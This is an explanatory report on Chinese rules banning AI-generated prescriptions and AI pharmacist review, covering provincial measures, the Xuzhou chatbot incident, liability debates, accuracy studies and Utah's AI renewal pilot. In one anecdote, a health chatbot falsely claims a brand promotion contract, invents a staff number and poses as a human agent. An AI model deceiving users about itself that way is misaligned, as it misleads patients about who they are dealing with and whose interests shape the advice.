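Jiang Yang, a lawyer in Hunan, told Wen Lijuan (2026) of *Legal Daily* that a seller would still break the rules if AI screened prescriptions and a pharmacist reviewed them only as a formality. Jiang also expects regulators to treat missing or incomplete review logs as violations in themselves. Fujian took a similar position in 2024, when it let internet hospitals use automated review systems as an aid if they had enough pharmacists to recheck the results.

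Other provisions bar sellers from showing a drug's instructions, uses or dosage until a pharmacist has approved the prescription, which makes it harder for buyers to choose a drug first and then find a disease to match. Sellers also may not give prescription drugs away with other purchases or promote them through livestreams. Wu Yiwen, a law professor at Wuhan University, told Wen that the guide's required order of diagnosis, prescription and sale was a response to the practice of choosing the drug first.

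The guide also requires sales platforms to use technical means to identify and block AI-generated and false prescriptions that pass through them, Zhang Chunxiang and colleagues report. This may be hard, because a prescription written by software and signed by a doctor looks like any other, and a platform that works with an outside hospital may never see the consultation. A platform with its own internet hospital can see the consultation, but it also profits from the sales it would have to block.

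Zheng Wei, a deputy director of drug supervision at the NMPA, told Zhang Yun and colleagues that the guide is an operating manual that fills in details missing from existing law. Sixth Tone's *China Tightens Online Pharmacy Rules on AI Use and Prescriptions* (2026) also reports that the guide is not formal law, but that industry officials expect it to make violations easier to identify, prove and penalise. Wu thinks that mass review by AI already violated the 2022 measures on online drug sales. Jiang told Wen that, under the laws behind the guide, a seller can be fined and have its earnings confiscated, and in serious cases can lose its licence. A platform that knowingly tolerates a violation shares liability with the seller.

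Zeng Yan reported in *People's Daily* on 12 June 2026 that the drug regulator, the NMPA, had published dozens of drug cases in recent years, nearly half of them involving online sales. Zeng listed AI prescribing and AI review among the industry's current abuses, more than four years after AI prescribing was banned. Caixin found that when the guide came out, some platforms still showed the uses of prescription drugs, and there was little checking of the diseases that buyers reported.

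### Jiangxi and Hainan

In June 2026 the drug regulator, health commission and healthcare security administration of Jiangxi, Hunan's eastern neighbour, jointly issued a *Notice on Comprehensively Regulating Prescription Drug Retail*. Under the notice, a pharmacy may direct a customer without a prescription to an internet hospital it has a contract with. The customer then requests the consultation under their real name, a doctor handles it personally, and pharmacists review the prescription twice. The notice forbids using AI to generate the prescription or adding one after the sale.

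As under the national rules, this route is open only to people who already have a diagnosis. Pharmacies are responsible for choosing the hospital. They may use only licensed physical institutions with insurance contracts, and may not use an internet hospital that engages in fake consultations or AI prescribing. The rule gives Jiangxi leverage over hospitals in other provinces, because its officials can punish local pharmacies that send customers to those hospitals.

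Shu Haijun describes how the agencies divide the work. Market regulators, who inspect shops, punish pharmacies that sell drugs without a prescription or a review, or that break the rules on commissioning prescriptions. The healthcare security administration joins them in cases of insurance fraud, such as billing the fund for one product and handing over another. The health commission punishes hospital doctors, including those at internet hospitals, who prescribe without a consultation. In cases of fake consultations and AI prescribing, all three agencies are to share data from their supervision platforms and punish offenders jointly.

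This arrangement should make it harder for a pharmacy and a hospital to blame each other. Shu does not report a fine or suspension specific to AI prescribing, so each agency probably has to use its existing powers. The categories also overlap. A doctor who signs a program's prescription without speaking to the patient has both prescribed without a consultation and taken part in AI prescribing, so the health commission could handle the case alone or the agencies could handle it jointly.

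Hainan, the island province with many internet hospitals, followed in July with measures that have almost the same title. Its drug regulator issued them alone, partly to carry out the NMPA's guide, according to Li Mengyao (2026) of *Hainan Daily*. The measures ban automatic prescribing by AI, fake consultations and prescriptions added after the sale. They also bar pharmacies from working with an internet hospital that has a record of violations in consultations or prescribing. This rule is easier to apply than Jiangxi's, because a pharmacy can look for a record more easily than it can judge how a hospital writes its prescriptions. However, it depends on officials having caught the hospital before.

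Hainan's measures also target sellers who alter data or hide sales records to avoid supervision. Officials can impose administrative penalties, refer crimes to the police or prosecutors, and put repeat offenders on a list of dishonest businesses. The drug regulator plans to work with the health and insurance authorities and has made prescription drug sales a priority of its annual safety campaign.

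The table sets out the main rules in order of date.

| Jurisdiction | Date | Issuing body | What the rules ban | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing (draft) | 21 August 2023 | Health commission | AI-generated prescriptions; AI in place of doctors | Health authorities |
| Fujian | 8 February 2024 | Health commission | AI-generated prescriptions; AI in place of doctors | Health authorities, using consultation records |
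| Shanghai | In force 1 September 2024 | Municipal authorities | AI-generated prescriptions; AI in place of doctors | City and district health authorities |
| Hunan | February 2025 | Healthcare security administration | AI-generated prescriptions from internet hospitals for use at insured pharmacies | Healthcare security administration |
| All of China | 25 May 2026 | NMPA | AI in place of the pharmacist's review | Drug regulators; platforms must also block AI prescriptions |
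| Jiangxi | June 2026 | Drug regulator, health commission and healthcare security administration | AI-generated prescriptions; pharmacies' use of internet hospitals that issue them | The three agencies jointly, with market regulators |
| Hainan | July 2026 | Drug regulator | AI-generated prescriptions; pharmacies' use of internet hospitals with a record of violations | Drug regulator, with health and insurance authorities |

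## When a physician uses AI: the 2026 dispute over where the ban begins

On 25 October 2026, a man surnamed Han took his grandmother to a hospital in Xuzhou, in the eastern province of Jiangsu, for high blood pressure. During the consultation, the doctor used a phone to ask Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot from ByteDance, about a drug. Han posted a video of it, and people across China began arguing about how far a doctor may rely on AI.

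### What happened in Xuzhou

Han and the hospital disagree about what the doctor did next. Han told Bai Zhongxia and Yang Zijuan (2026) of Dafeng News that the family had informed the doctor of the patient's high uric acid and allergy to the "-dipine" group of blood-pressure drugs. By the family's account, the doctor offered to look something up, and Doubao's answer was that the patient could take the drug. Han refused when the doctor got ready to prescribe it. A member of the hospital's staff told the same reporters that the doctor had looked up a new drug, found it unsuitable and prescribed nothing.

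In the video, the phone displays "use with caution, avoid if possible." That warning fits the hospital's version slightly better, although a chatbot can list such warnings and still recommend the drug. In both versions, the patient left without a prescription, and any prescription would have come from the doctor.

In November, *Clarifying the Legal Boundaries of AI Diagnosis and Treatment* (2026), an analysis by Legal Daily's public opinion centre, discussed a video of a blood-pressure consultation without naming the hospital. The video is almost certainly of the Xuzhou case, because the analysis quotes the same words from the screen.

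Some commentators defended the doctor. A Jiguang News (2026) commentary compared the search to opening a medical book, but advised doctors to tell patients what they are checking. Xiang Ling of the *Xiaoxiang Morning Herald* (2026), a Hunan newspaper, cited the 2022 Rules and concluded that looking up a drug is quite different from automatically generating a prescription. Xiang still thought the family's worry was reasonable. Hospitals should decide which AI tools doctors may use, which answers need a second check and whether to record searches.

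The 2022 Rules govern online care, however, and this happened in an ordinary consulting room, so they apply only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close. Du Yuantai, vice-president of Beijing Hospital, told Yao in 2022 that the Rules applied existing requirements for physical hospitals to online care. If Du is right, a doctor in a clinic who lets a chatbot prescribe breaks the ordinary prescribing rules, but an inspector could not cite Article 21.

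Many doctors use these tools. *Doctors Who Use Doubao in the Consulting Room* (2026), a feature on the news site Huxiu, cites a survey of 647 medical workers by DXY, an online community for doctors. In the previous three months, 98.5% had used AI at work, and 81.4% had used Doubao. People who answer an online community's survey may be keener on new technology than other doctors, so these figures may overstate how common the practice is.

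### What the government encourages

Official policy favours AI that assists doctors. In November 2025 the NHC and four other bodies published opinions on promoting and regulating AI in healthcare (*Gazette of the National Health Commission*, 2025, document 30). The opinions cover 24 uses of AI in eight areas, according to CCTV News' *Five Authorities Issue Opinions on Promoting and Regulating the Application* (2025). Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025) reports that nearly all primary-level institutions, including village clinics, should have AI that assists with diagnosis and treatment by 2030.

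An earlier NHC document, the *Reference Guide to AI Application Scenarios in the Health Sector* (2024), describes this assistance in detail. Software may suggest diagnoses, tests and drugs to a general practitioner. It may also check for drug interactions and warn of problems while a doctor writes a prescription. In traditional Chinese medicine, it may recommend a whole course of treatment, including the herbal formula.

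The guide also encourages the use of software to "automatically generate" medical records, the same phrase Article 21 uses in its ban on software-generated prescriptions. None of the guide's scenarios has software generate a prescription, but in one it generates a treatment plan for the doctor to consider, and a plan can name drugs.

Automatically generated consultation records could make the ban harder to enforce. Huxiu reports that AI may fill in symptoms from a template, and that hospital staff who check the records struggle to tell which are real. In Fujian, officials look for suspicious prescriptions by comparing them with consultation records, but the two will match if the same program writes both.

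### From looking up a drug to issuing a prescription

A doctor is clearly allowed to look up a drug and then decide what to prescribe, online or in a clinic. Article 21 bans generating a prescription and Article 13 bans replacing the doctor, and a search does neither. The NHC's 2024 guide also encourages software that advises doctors on medication.

A doctor surnamed Hong gave Huxiu an example. A 52-year-old woman who took methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis had a urinary infection. Halfway through prescribing co-trimoxazole, a common antibiotic, Hong thought the two drugs might interact. Both leave the body through the kidneys, so the antibiotic can raise the level of methotrexate in the blood. Hong's drug reference book was in another office, so the doctor asked Doubao and then changed the prescription.

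Legal Daily warns in its analysis that doctors and hospitals may still be liable for breaching privacy if they upload a patient's sensitive information to an outside model during such a search. Hong avoided this problem by typing in only the names of the drugs and the side effect.

It is undecided whether software may draft a prescription that the doctor then edits. Article 21 requires the doctor to write the prescription personally and makes no exception for drafts. A hospital could argue that a draft is not a prescription until a doctor signs it, and that a doctor who corrects the dose has made the decision. The 2024 guide supports this argument, since it already allows software to recommend the drug, and patients gain little if the doctor has to retype the name. But a reference guide cannot override the Rules. Article 40 leaves their interpretation to the NHC, which is not known to have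 published one on drafts. A cautious hospital would let software suggest drugs and have the doctor enter them.

If the doctor approves the draft within seconds, without considering the case, the prescription is probably illegal. Neither article sets a minimum time, but a doctor who has not read the draft has in effect let software take over, which Article 13 forbids. The closest expert opinion is Jiang Yang's remark to Wen that a pharmacist's perfunctory check does not make AI screening legal. The remark concerned prescription review, so it too applies only by analogy, but the analogy is strong because both signatures are supposed to mean that a qualified person has made a judgement.

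Speed alone would be weak evidence, but an inspector would have a stronger case against a doctor who had approved hundreds of drafts in a few seconds each and never rejected one.

When software issues the prescription alone, an internet hospital clearly violates both articles, even if the prescription carries a doctor's name.

### Who answers for a mistake

One argument for the ban is that a machine cannot take responsibility. After Hunan's notice, Zhuang Yiqiang, a former secretary of the Chinese Hospital Association, said in Global Times' *Banning AI from prescribing medicines aims to safeguard people's health* (2025) that an "AI doctor" is a machine and so cannot have the right to prescribe. If it could, Zhuang added, it would be difficult to decide whom to hold accountable after an accident.

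The first part of this argument describes the law more than it justifies it, because lawmakers could give software a limited right to prescribe. The point about accountability is stronger. A doctor who prescribes carelessly can lose their licence, so they have a personal reason to refuse a doubtful request. A company can pay compensation, but a rich one may treat this as a cost of doing business.

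Chinese law is also better suited to AI that assists physicians than to AI that replaces them. According to Legal Daily's analysis, existing law mainly covers harm from medical care and harm from defective medical products. Responsibility is less clear if the software makes the decision itself. The Supreme People's Court began to address this on 7 September 2026, when it issued its first guidance on AI disputes, according to *From AI Consultations and Drug Recommendations to One-Click Orders* (2026), a feature from the Shanghai outlet Shangguan News. Under the guidance, judges should consider how AI was used and the nature and size of the risk. As courts decide more cases, uncertainty about who is liable will become a weaker reason for the ban.

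Making the doctor responsible can also be unfair. If a platform expects a doctor to approve hundreds of drafts a day, the doctor takes the blame for a system that somebody else designed. *Study Times*, quoted in Legal Daily's analysis, calls for the law to state that AI cannot replace a doctor's judgement. It also calls for rules on how carefully doctors must check AI output and who must prove that a software fault caused the harm. These rules would protect doctors who had checked properly and give hospitals a reason to allow them enough time to check.

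### Plausible errors and hurried signatures

The other main argument is that AI makes mistakes. Wu Yiwen, the Wuhan University law professor, told Wen that AI is already quite accurate when it reviews prescriptions. But Wu said a pharmacist must make the final decision, because AI can still "hallucinate" an opinion that looks reasonable and contains a fatal error. However, a tired pharmacist or doctor is most likely to miss errors that look plausible.

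Shangguan News reported an extreme example of hallucination. A patient surnamed Hu asked a health chatbot about discomfort after a filling and got contradictory answers and a recommendation for a dental product. When Hu objected, the chatbot apologised and claimed that the platform had a promotion contract with the brand. It then gave a staff number and claimed to be a human customer service agent. The platform told Hu that neither the contract nor the staff number existed.

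Another user, surnamed Chen, described a sore tongue to an app, which within seconds recommended a mouth spray and gave a link to buy it. The spray contained alcohol, which was unsuitable for broken skin in the mouth, and using it hurt. These anecdotes concern advice to consumers and don't establish how often such errors happen.

Wang Lixiang, a former head of emergency medicine at a military hospital, told Global Times that patients without medical training cannot describe their illnesses accurately, which misleads an AI working alone. A doctor interviewed by Huxiu had a patient with a lung nodule who demanded surgery because of Doubao's advice, and the doctor found that a more professionally worded question got a different answer. Doctors who work online face a similar problem, since they often depend on what the patient types. Shen Qi, a researcher at Fudan University, told Shangguan News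 that medical AI should be good at refusing, asking further questions and referring patients to a doctor. A company that earns money when the patient buys the drug has little reason to build software that often refuses.

Critics of the ban can answer that a human signature adds little if the signer has no time to read the prescription. The NMPA's 2025 draft would have allowed a pharmacist 96 seconds per prescription. In a study of 138 prescriptions, human reviewers averaged 276 seconds per prescription, so 300 would have taken them 23 hours rather than 8. This is a good argument for giving reviewers more time, but removing them would be justified only if the software did better without them.

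### What the studies measured

That study, by Ju, Tang and colleagues (2025), is *Evaluation of AI Tools Assisting Prescription Review for Medicare Dual-channel Outpatient Dispensing*, published in a medical journal of Hunan Normal University. They asked four chatbots to find errors and unsuitable drugs in prescriptions from one hospital's records for January to March 2025, all for insured drugs that patients collect from an outside pharmacy. They treated the human reviewers' findings as correct. The abstract gives results for three of the four chatbots.

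| Reviewer | Average time | Sound prescriptions wrongly flagged | Faulty prescriptions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 276 seconds | – | – |
| Tencent Yuanbao | 90 seconds | 9.23% | 62.5% |
| Doubao | 36 seconds | 3.08% | 12.5% |
| Kimi Chat | 20 seconds | 3.08% | 75% |

The chatbots were much faster, but two of them missed most of the faulty prescriptions. The percentages fit a sample with only eight faulty prescriptions, of which Doubao missed one, Yuanbao five and Kimi six. One more miss would have doubled Doubao's miss rate. Doubao's "detection rate" was only 62.5%, or five out of eight, perhaps because it flagged some faulty prescriptions for the wrong reason.

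The study tested early 2025 models, so their error rates are a poor guide to what current ones can do. It also used the human reviewers' findings as the answer key, so even a better chatbot would have lost marks for spotting an error the reviewers had missed. Doctors had written all the prescriptions, so the study did not test whether a chatbot could choose a drug.

Microsoft's results are far more favourable to AI. On 22 October 2026 the company published a study in *Science* that compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases. MAI-DxO makes a language model act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and choose tests. Microsoft introduced the system in a 2025 paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, which explains this kind of simulation. The doctor or the AI starts with a short summary of the case and must request any other information. A separate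 language model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it specifically.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that in the October 2026 study, the AI correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%. This is strong evidence that AI can now diagnose better than many doctors, at least when the facts are available on request, and it weakens any defence of the ban that depends on doctors being more accurate.

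A separate study, published in *Science* on 30 April 2026, included real emergency cases from a Boston hospital. An OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis and care decisions, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026). A summary by the medical reference service epocrates (2026) recommends using such models for second opinions until researchers have tested them during live patient care.

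None of these studies tested unsupervised prescribing. Diagnosis is also a smaller part of the work in Chinese internet hospitals, because patients must already have been diagnosed before they use one. The online doctor must check whether the patient's condition has changed, whether the drug still suits them and whether the records are genuine. Accuracy also does not remove the conflict of interest behind drug-first prescribing, because a drug seller can instruct even an accurate model to approve as many sales as possible.

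### Prescription renewals in Utah

The US state of Utah is moving towards AI prescribing, which China forbids. In January 2026 it announced an agreement letting software from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The pilot covers 192 drugs, and the state will not enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic while the company keeps to the contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). In the first phase, a physician checks each renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those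 recommendations. At the launch, the company had told Deseret News (2026) that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The sample was small, but disagreement over about one recommended renewal in eleven is a good reason to keep the physicians' checks for now. Critics quoted by Drug Topics (2026) object that the software cannot measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing blood-pressure medication. In May the state was still considering whether to require access to patients' existing health records, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), whereas China's Rules already require patients to supply theirs. A Chinese internet hospital might be able to defend the pilot's first phase, but it would violate Article 21 as soon as the physicians' checks stopped.
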